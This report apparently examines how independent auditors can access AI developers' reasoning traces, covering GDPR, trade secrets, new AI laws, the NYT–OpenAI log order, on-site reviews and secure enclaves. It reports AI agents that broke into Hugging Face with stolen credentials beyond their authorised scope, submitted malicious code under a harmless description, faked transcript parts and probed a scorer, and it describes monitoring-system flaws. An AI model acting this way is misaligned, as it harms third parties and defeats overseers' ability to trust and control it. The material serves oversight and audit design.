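Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, limits personal data to what the purpose requires. Whoever arranges the sharing should therefore record why counts, summaries or the auditor's own test runs wouldn't be enough.

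If a developer replaces the names in a trace with consistent placeholders such as CUSTOMER-1 but keeps the list of real names, the GDPR still applies to the developer's copy. It may not apply to the auditor's copy. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But a trace may identify someone without a name, for example by mentioning a job title, an illness and a date in the same paragraph. Whoever arranges the sharing should therefore assume that the GDPR still applies unless someone has tried to identify people from the redacted traces and failed.

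Sending the data outside Europe requires a further legal mechanism, and letting an auditor abroad view it remotely generally counts as sending it. American companies can receive the data if they join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. A non-profit such as METR may not be eligible, because the framework relies on US agencies with limited authority over non-profits. The non-profit could instead sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, but the sender would have to assess whether American law undermines them.

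### What the developer has promised

A developer's privacy policy can rule out sharing that the law would otherwise allow. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. Policies commonly let a developer share data with service providers that work for it, and with authorities when the law requires it. An auditor acting as a processor could count as a service provider. An independent auditor that publishes its own findings doesn't fit either category very well.

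In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI described plans for automated systems to look for safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks might be escalated to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The post doesn't mention outside auditors. An auditor would need to read conversations that the systems passed as harmless to check them for missed problems, but under this plan no human would read those conversations. OpenAI also plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that nobody else can read them, "even OpenAI". If it does, it may have no readable customer conversations to give an auditor.

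A developer that expects audits could say in its policy, for example, "We may let independent safety auditors read a sample of conversations, after we remove details that identify you." It should add this clause before collecting the data, because applying a new clause to old conversations is legally riskier, especially if users had reason to think no outsider would read them.

Developers often make stronger promises to business customers. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's outputs after answering, so it has nothing to give an auditor later. The customer may still have its own copy, so an auditor checking the customer's agents needs the customer to supply the records and the developer to decrypt the reasoning, under an agreement that all three sign.

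Keeping data longer so that an auditor can read it may break the same contracts. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case. The Decoder reported that some companies thought this could breach OpenAI's contracts with them, because their confidential data would stay on its systems for longer and might reach third parties. Longer retention is also a privacy issue. "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for," Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Whoever arranges the audit can reduce the conflict by choosing a future week for it and keeping only a sample from that week.

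### Whether showing a secret destroys it

Developers sometimes object that giving an auditor a trade secret would end its legal protection. That is true only if they do it carelessly.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a very similar test, which requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances." Neither law requires perfect secrecy. Information stays protected when a company shares it with engineers or suppliers who must keep it confidential.

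In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to protect its confidentiality. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement takes on that obligation. To show that it took reasonable measures to keep the traces secret, the developer should also limit who can open them, mark the sensitive ones, keep a record of access and require the auditor to return or delete any copies.

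Suppose an auditor learns from the Kestrel trace that the grader never checks for edited tests. If the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement, the developer can still sue a rival that bribes the auditor for that detail. If the auditor publishes the detail in a report with the developer's approval, it is no longer secret and any rival may use it.

Some US courts have held that a trade secret lost its protection when the confidentiality agreement covering it expired. A three-year agreement may be long enough to protect a release date but too short to protect a training method. The agreement can instead require the auditor to keep the information confidential for as long as it remains secret.

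An auditor can still disclose trade secrets in some cases despite the agreement. US law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. The EU directive has an exception for revealing misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest.

So the law gives developers little reason to refuse a careful auditor, though the practical risk of a leak remains.

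### Laws that give outsiders access

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Developers qualify if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's section on the developer's published safety framework, which must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

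The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for that job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act doesn't name reasoning traces, but this requirement implicitly covers them in some audits. If a developer states in its framework that a monitor reads its agents' reasoning and catches attempts to escape control, an auditor can hardly confirm this without reading some of that reasoning. A developer might reply that a compliance audit needs only the monitor's design documents and test results. The phrase "reasonably necessary" allows that argument, and no court has had reason to settle it because the first audits are more than a year away.

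Under the Act, the developer may protect what it shows the auditor by requiring the auditor to work on its premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and imposing confidentiality. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The report must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to learn whether the auditor saw any traces. Any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state's emergency-management agency or attorney general are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

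The other American laws are less useful to someone seeking traces. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, notes that neither California nor New York required independent audits. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also says that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, although the Illinois Act otherwise generally follows the other two laws.

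California has since enacted AB 1405 and SB 813. In the versions debated in 2025, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, and SB 813 let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Both bills dealt mainly with who may audit or certify AI systems, and neither mentioned reasoning traces. The final acts may differ substantially from those versions, so anyone arranging an audit in California should check them for any right to see a developer's records.

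In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to assess whether the developer of a general-purpose model is complying. If the Commission finds that information insufficient, or suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't mention reasoning traces, but these powers seem wide enough to cover them. Anyone who obtains information this way must protect trade secrets and other confidential material.

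These powers belong to the Commission, so an auditor such as METR can't use them unless the Commission appoints it. But developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. This includes the models' chains of thought where these are available. Models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe are exempt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta declined.

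| Law or code | Who gets access | Are reasoning traces mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Implied if the audit reasonably needs them |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813, 2025 versions | Enrolled auditors and approved certifiers, on terms the final acts set | Absent |
| New York RAISE Act | No independent auditor required | Absent |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Implied by its powers to demand information and test models |
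| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Named, for models the evaluators test |

The code is voluntary, and its commitment on chains of thought applies to evaluators' own tests. None of these texts expressly gives a private auditor the right to read the reasoning in customers' conversations.

### The order for 20 million conversations

The closest thing to a legal test of sharing customer records on a large scale is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission, and the case is now one of a group of lawsuits in a federal court in New York. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and OpenAI resisted on behalf of its users.

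The two sides first argued over the size of the sample. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the news organisations accepted. They chose the conversations from a list that showed dates and other details but no text, and OpenAI began retrieving them and removing personal details.

In October the news organisations wanted all of that sample. OpenAI (2025) opposed this in a court filing, proposing instead to search the sample for text related to the plaintiffs' articles and hand over only the matches. The plaintiffs themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to match, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI argued that the rest belonged to people with no connection to the case, some of whom had written about their finances, immigration status or relationships.

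OpenAI also argued that removing names wasn't enough. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI cited an appeals-court ruling about wiretaps, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which the judges said that a regulator had no right to irrelevant conversations even if the government had recorded them lawfully.

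Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. They did so mainly because conversations without copied articles could still be relevant. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which in US copyright law permits some copying without permission. That defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals, and National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that answers to a broad range of questions could reveal such competition. The news organisations also wanted experts to measure how often ChatGPT invented material and attributed it to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. A search for copied articles could miss evidence of both the competition and the false attributions.

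Judge Stein accepted that ChatGPT users had "sincere" privacy interests, but distinguished the users from people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He relied on three safeguards, which Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) also lists: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a protective order limited how the parties could use it.

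OpenAI says it has complied. Its de-identification was meant to remove passwords and other sensitive information as well as names. The company said only the news organisations' outside lawyers and technical consultants would be able to see the conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. The sample covered consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats.

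We can learn little about hidden reasoning from the order, because most of the period came before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and OpenAI's objection doesn't mention reasoning traces.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered these conversations and that the parties were to discuss privacy protections for them in a confidential meeting. The news organisations have also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and concealing search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright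 Fight*). As of November 2, 2026, the court had not ruled on fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### What a voluntary audit can take from the case

The judges' reasoning about relevance should help auditors. OpenAI wanted to search for conversations that matched a known problem, but an auditor checking a monitor needs to find problems that nobody has searched for yet. If a developer offers only the conversations its own software selected, the auditor can use the same reasoning to argue for a random sample, usually of far fewer than 20 million conversations.

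The three safeguards are also a sensible starting point. A developer that has de-identified 20 million conversations for an opponent in court can't easily claim that doing so for a few thousand is impossible. But the judges didn't measure how many personal details the process missed, and Judge Stein had to decide only whether Judge Wang's order was clearly wrong or contrary to law, not whether the arrangement was the best available.

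The court's authority doesn't extend to a voluntary audit. OpenAI could tell its users that it had fought the order and had to obey it, but a developer that invites an auditor in has chosen to share the data and must justify that choice under its own policy. A judge can also punish violations of a protective order, whereas an auditor's confidentiality agreement is a private contract, so the developer has to sue if the auditor breaks it.

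European law widens the gap. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not by itself sufficient grounds for a transfer, and a voluntary audit has no order at all. The judges also approved the whole sample even though OpenAI had offered a narrower search. Under the GDPR's minimisation principle, an arranger would have to explain why a narrower search wasn't enough. An audit of missed cases has a good explanation, but the arranger should write it down before any data is transferred.

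The point about voluntary disclosure is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT has at least chosen to give it to OpenAI. Maria Okafor gave her order to a shop, whose agent put it into a transcript. A court might still allow an auditor to see her order, but it would need a reason other than voluntary disclosure to the developer.

Developers may also worry that sharing once will make it harder to refuse later. Judge Wang asked why an order requiring Anthropic to produce five million records in another case wasn't a useful guide. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its records voluntarily, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy. A developer that shares its traces with an auditor should expect someone to cite the disclosure in a later dispute, and can reduce the risk by recording why it agreed and which safeguards it required.

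An auditor's own copy could become evidence too. American courts can order people outside a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't by itself prevent that. An auditor that never takes a copy away has much less to hand over. Courts can also forbid deletion. OpenAI, for example, had to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The auditor should therefore promise to delete its copies only to the extent the law permits, and to tell the developer promptly about any demand for them.

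## Reading traces on the developer's premises

An auditor can read raw traces without taking a copy by going to the developer's offices and working on machines that stay there. The Illinois Act lets developers require this once its audits begin in 2028. OpenAI tried it twice in the summer of 2026, both times with METR and Redwood Research.

Auditors don't always need to visit the developer to read raw traces. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model's raw chain of thought through its API, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR was running its own tests, so the traces contained no customer data. A visit is worthwhile mainly for records the auditor didn't create, such as those from training runs, internal agent work and customer traffic.

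### How a visit works

Before the visit, the two sides agree on the questions, the dates the traces must cover and who will come. The developer copies the traces to a restricted store, cancels any working passwords in them and installs the search software the auditor wants. The auditor should try that software on a few invented transcripts first. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's safety filters initially hindered the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking and the reviewers were using an OpenAI model. OpenAI then let them use the model without those filters, which METR called crucial.

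During the visit, the reviewers leave their phones and laptops outside and use the developer's machines. An employee stays with them, fetches more data when they ask for it and arranges interviews with staff. The machines record which traces each reviewer opens, and the employee can hear what the reviewers ask. Staff may be less frank with a colleague listening, so the auditor should ask to hold some interviews without the employee present.

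Only agreed material leaves the premises when a visit ends, and the developer checks it before sending it to the reviewers. If they were checking how often the shop's refund agent used a manager's login, they could receive a count, such as 14 runs out of 200, and two or three redacted excerpts, without any customer names. The morning after the first visit to OpenAI, the company sent the reviewers' unfinished draft and some supporting material to the reviewers' own accounts, and they finished the draft elsewhere.

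The developer should keep the traces and the reviewers' working files unchanged for some time after the report comes out. Otherwise nobody can check a disputed finding against them.

### Three visits to study the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI and the reviewers reached their agreement on July 29, 2026. The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was working under contract to METR. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

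The agreement set seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the reviewers back twice, and they spent six days on site in all.

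| Visit | What the reviewers had | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | A partial account, with no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with time to study the message board | Roughly when each action happened, and that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts |
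| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote which messages, how the agents' joint projects developed, and that some agents had faked parts of their transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like that finds the agents a company already suspects. The reviewers wrote in their first draft that they didn't know how complete the data were, and on August 3 they proposed a wider set. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the wider set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

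On the second visit, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. After they reported this in their next draft, OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much fuller set using a simple search that the reviewers could inspect. METR estimates that the final set held a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main board.

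The extra data corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The reviewers had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

The published terms did not entitle the reviewers to more data. They got it by measuring what was missing and putting the result in a draft that OpenAI knew they meant to publish. The planned publication may have influenced OpenAI, though METR credits the company for its willingness to share. If a developer is less willing, the agreement should give the auditor a right to further data and at least one return visit.

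### Why AI agents did most of the reading

The reviewers had around 1,300 transcripts, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to warn a human. The agents rated each passage they found from 1 to 5 for importance. Other agents read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up their conclusions. The reviewers read many of the board's messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts.

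OpenAI's limit on how fast they could use the model mattered a great deal. It started at 40 million tokens a minute and rose to 400 million by the third visit. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, a single search of the full set would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. An auditor who negotiates access to the traces but not enough computing capacity to search them could spend most of a two-day visit waiting.

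The analysing agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had a second agent re-examine the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

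A second opinion from the same model is a poor check because it may share the first one's bias. Another problem was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if it had.

Using OpenAI's model did avoid the need to send the traces to another company. An auditor could keep that advantage without relying only on the developer's model by also running an open-weight model from a different company on the developer's machines. That model may be less capable, but passages on which the two models disagreed would be a good place for people to start reading.

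The agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to read. On their last visit, the reviewers didn't have time to go through most of the results for three of the 12 searches. They needed more people or more days to do that, and more computing wouldn't have helped.

### The limit of thirty excerpts

The reviewers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The reviewers chose the 30 they considered most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets.

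A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a direct quotation. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," so readers can see for themselves that it knew Hugging Face was off limits. Another passage appears only as a paraphrase, in which an agent asks whether a plan is ethical and within the scope of its task. Readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgment that the original was about ethics and that the agent was really in doubt.

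Paraphrasing also requires the writer to understand the passage, and raw reasoning is often cryptic. In one case, an agent was considering whether a new way of cheating would work. The reviewers were so unsure what the agent's reasoning meant that they left out even a paraphrase, which would have seemed more precise than their understanding. A raw quotation would have let other researchers try to interpret it.

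It is hard to see what the limit protected. 100 short excerpts are almost as useless as 30 for training a model. The additional excerpts might have given clues to how OpenAI trained its unreleased model, but so might any one of the 30. A company dealing with an emergency can apply a numerical limit quickly, but judging each passage by what a competitor could do with it would protect the real secrets better and allow the company to share more of the evidence.

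### What critics said of the scope

When the report came out, some readers objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. METR gives the official start as June 26, but nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The period left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as what happened after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

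Critics also pointed out that the reviewers couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the reviewers couldn't test the reasons the agents wrote down.

The harshest critics said the report wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and the people who wrote it depended on OpenAI for their next invitation. One argued that METR should have withdrawn and given its reasons.

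The critics are right that the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR lists these gaps itself and calls its answers preliminary. With six days on site, this was clearly a narrow investigation. METR had said in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, as The Decoder reported.

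Withdrawing would have been worse, because the public would have had only OpenAI's account. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents. The reviewers at least describe it, so readers know that it clearly told the agents to use one particular software flaw and warned them that any other approach would count as a failure.

People may still mistake a review of the agents for a review of the company. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the reviewers' work. The reviewers had not seen that report, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

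### The pilot on OpenAI's monitoring system

A second exercise overlapped with the first. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

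OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers had no right to disclose any redactions on their own. Someone who reads only the summary therefore can't tell whether the reviewers wanted to add something. The Hugging Face report, in contrast, opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions.

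There are good reasons to keep a detailed account of a monitor's weak points private. The pilot was also meant to test deep access, not to give a full public account of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

A more serious shortcoming is that nobody outside OpenAI has checked the repairs. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had also examined the system as it stood on July 21 or earlier, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so the public summary described a system at least three months out of date. With one more day on site, the same two researchers could have repeated their tests. If the vulnerabilities were gone, they could have said so without revealing anything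 confidential, and the public would have had better evidence than OpenAI's assurance.

### Which risks a visit reduces

Reading traces on the developer's premises greatly reduces the risk of a bulk leak. If the traces never leave the developer's machines, a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems can't steal them, and a court can't order the auditor to hand them over. This protection matters because METR has had two security incidents.

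Some trace text still leaves the premises in drafts and notes. The Hugging Face reviewers did much of their writing off site, so some of the 100 or so raw excerpts were presumably on their own computers for a while. The excerpts are a tiny fraction of the text in the 1,300 transcripts, but the reviewers had picked them because they were revealing. The auditor should store drafts as carefully as traces and delete old versions once the report is out.

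A visit does much less to protect the people whose data are in the traces. An outsider still sees Maria Okafor's order when reading it on the developer's screen, and the developer still needs a legal basis for showing it. The transcripts that OpenAI shared were unredacted. The agents had collected stolen Hugging Face credentials and broken into a rented cloud workspace that had access to someone's email login, and the owners had no say in who read about it. Working on site makes such details unlikely to end up on the internet, but it isn't a substitute for removing those the audit doesn't need.

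An escort also cannot stop a reviewer from remembering a training method. Sending only one researcher from each organisation, as in the pilot, limits how many people learn the secret, but it also leaves fewer people to catch a colleague's mistake.

Visits can also lead to accidents if reviewers have access to live systems. The Hugging Face reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set of data. That protected OpenAI from accidents, but it made the reviewers dependent on OpenAI staff to find the right files. Read-only access to a complete copy of the data would avoid both problems.

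### What the arrangement costs the audit

The reviewers spent six days on site, but the whole process took four weeks, from the agreement on July 29 to publication on August 26. OpenAI and the reviewers exchanged comments and redactions for five days after the last visit. Working on site also means that reviewers can't open another transcript whenever they need to check something, and a small organisation can't have its best people at several developers at once.

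Other researchers can't repeat the work either. METR published its methods in detail, including the search term that selected most of the transcripts, but only OpenAI has the data. The reviewers themselves didn't have time to redo all of their analysis on the full set of transcripts, so some findings come from the first two visits and the smaller set. Their list of searches from the first visit ends with some that they "no longer recall", which a log kept on the developer's machines would have preserved. The auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, so that a later reviewer can confirm that the files are the same.

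The loss of independence is harder to measure. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the model that did most of the reading and decided whether there would be another visit. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and its report includes plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI. But METR also admits that worries about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting decisions. If the agreement fixes the number of visits in advance and another funder pays for the computing, a reviewer has less to lose by annoying the host.

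### When a review is too constrained

The conclusions in a report from an on-site review can range from sound to worthless. Readers should be wary of a conclusion if the reviewers can't estimate what share of the relevant traces they saw, or if the developer picked the traces by searching for a problem it already knew about. They should also be wary if the reviewers ran out of time to check the analysis behind the conclusion, or aren't free to say that a redaction matters. The Hugging Face report has mixed results on these tests.

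| Conclusion | How well the review supports it |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Well. The transcripts covered nearly all the agents on the main board, though an AI model did the counting |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Fairly well. An AI model found this interest in 97 of 100 agents and judged it the main motive for about 60, but the reviewers had no time to check its work closely |
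| The agents seldom tried to deceive people | Weakly. It rests on searches by a model that tended to take the agents' side |
| Something in training caused the behaviour | Not at all. The question was out of scope |
| OpenAI has fixed the problem | Not at all. The question was out of scope |

A developer may want to cite the whole report as evidence for the last of these. The auditor can make that harder by listing the excluded questions on the first page, next to the findings, and by refusing to let the developer describe the review as covering them. If the developer won't accept the list, the auditor should decline the visit, because the public would probably take the auditor's name on the report as an endorsement of claims the auditor had no chance to check.

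## Analysing traces without showing them to the auditor

When an auditor visits the developer's offices, the traces stay on the developer's machines, but the auditor still reads them. An auditor who needs only a number, such as how often the shop's refund agent used a manager's login, could instead send software to count the cases without seeing any traces.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers studied Dailymotion, a French video site, in roughly this way in 2023. Dailymotion put records of its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers invented data to use while writing their code. The company then reviewed the code and let it run on the real records. The researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. Because they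 never saw the records, neither side had to go through a long legal review.

A developer could do the same with reasoning traces, but the auditor would have to trust the developer a great deal. Dailymotion could read the researchers' code and refuse any question. A dishonest company could also run different code or make up the answer. A secure enclave makes both kinds of cheating much harder.

### How a secure enclave works

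The operator of an ordinary server can read the data in its memory. The operator can also promise to run one program, then run another and send back false results. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment designed to prevent both. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts that make this possible.

**Memory encryption.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

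**Measurement.** Encryption would protect even a program that secretly sent the traces to a competitor, so both parties need to know what is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the analysis program, the machine calculates a digital fingerprint of it, which would differ if the software had been changed.

**Attestation.** The auditor first sends a random number. The chip then signs a statement containing that number, the list of fingerprints and an encryption key. It signs with a private key derived from its secret numbers, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The auditor uses the encryption key to encrypt whatever it sends next, so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

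**Reproducible builds.** A fingerprint can confirm that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. The software's makers therefore publish the source code in a form that anyone can build into an identical program with the same fingerprint. A single outsider who rebuilds it and gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

Both parties can approve the program before either shares any data. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the enclave's fingerprint before sending a balance.

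Approval is harder when the code is secret, as the code for running a commercial model usually is. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. The other side can't read the hidden code but knows that the code can't send secrets out.

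Users still have to trust the manufacturer for the chip's lowest-level software, which is closed. They also have to trust that the manufacturer and the server's operator won't collude against them.

### Why the auditor needs secrets too

Developers usually raise confidentiality to protect themselves, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that auditors need it too. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's API sends the developer every test question in readable form. If those questions get into training data, even by accident, the model's later scores mean little. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

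Contracts forbid such use, and some developers offer not to store the questions. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify this. The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark were worried enough to test OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withhold their fully private set.

A developer can also exploit its knowledge of the method without seeing any of the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it normally knows when an outsider is testing its model.

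An auditor of stored traces needs to keep its searches secret from the developer. If the developer learns in advance that the auditor will look for agents borrowing a manager's login, it could withhold those runs, or fix that one problem and ignore similar ones. After a supervised visit, the developer knows what the auditor searched for, so the auditor is unlikely to surprise the same company with those searches a year later.

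An auditor that keeps its methods secret from the developer can also find less. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by giving auditors more information about the model. With stored traces, the auditor can keep its searches secret until the results are fixed, then explain them so that the developer can point out mistakes.

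### The pilots so far

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried an enclave with the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential test. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

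The trial was a rehearsal, because neither side had a real secret at stake. It also left the model's design visible to the institute's researcher and the institute's evaluation code visible to Anthropic.

The next year, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B inside an Amazon enclave. Its main addition was a public log. The enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test and the result, and anyone who later uses the model can check that it is the one the auditor tested. This guards against a developer submitting a well-behaved model for the audit and selling a different one.

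The paper's enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models, so it processed only 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU's cost is for an ordinary processor with no enclave.

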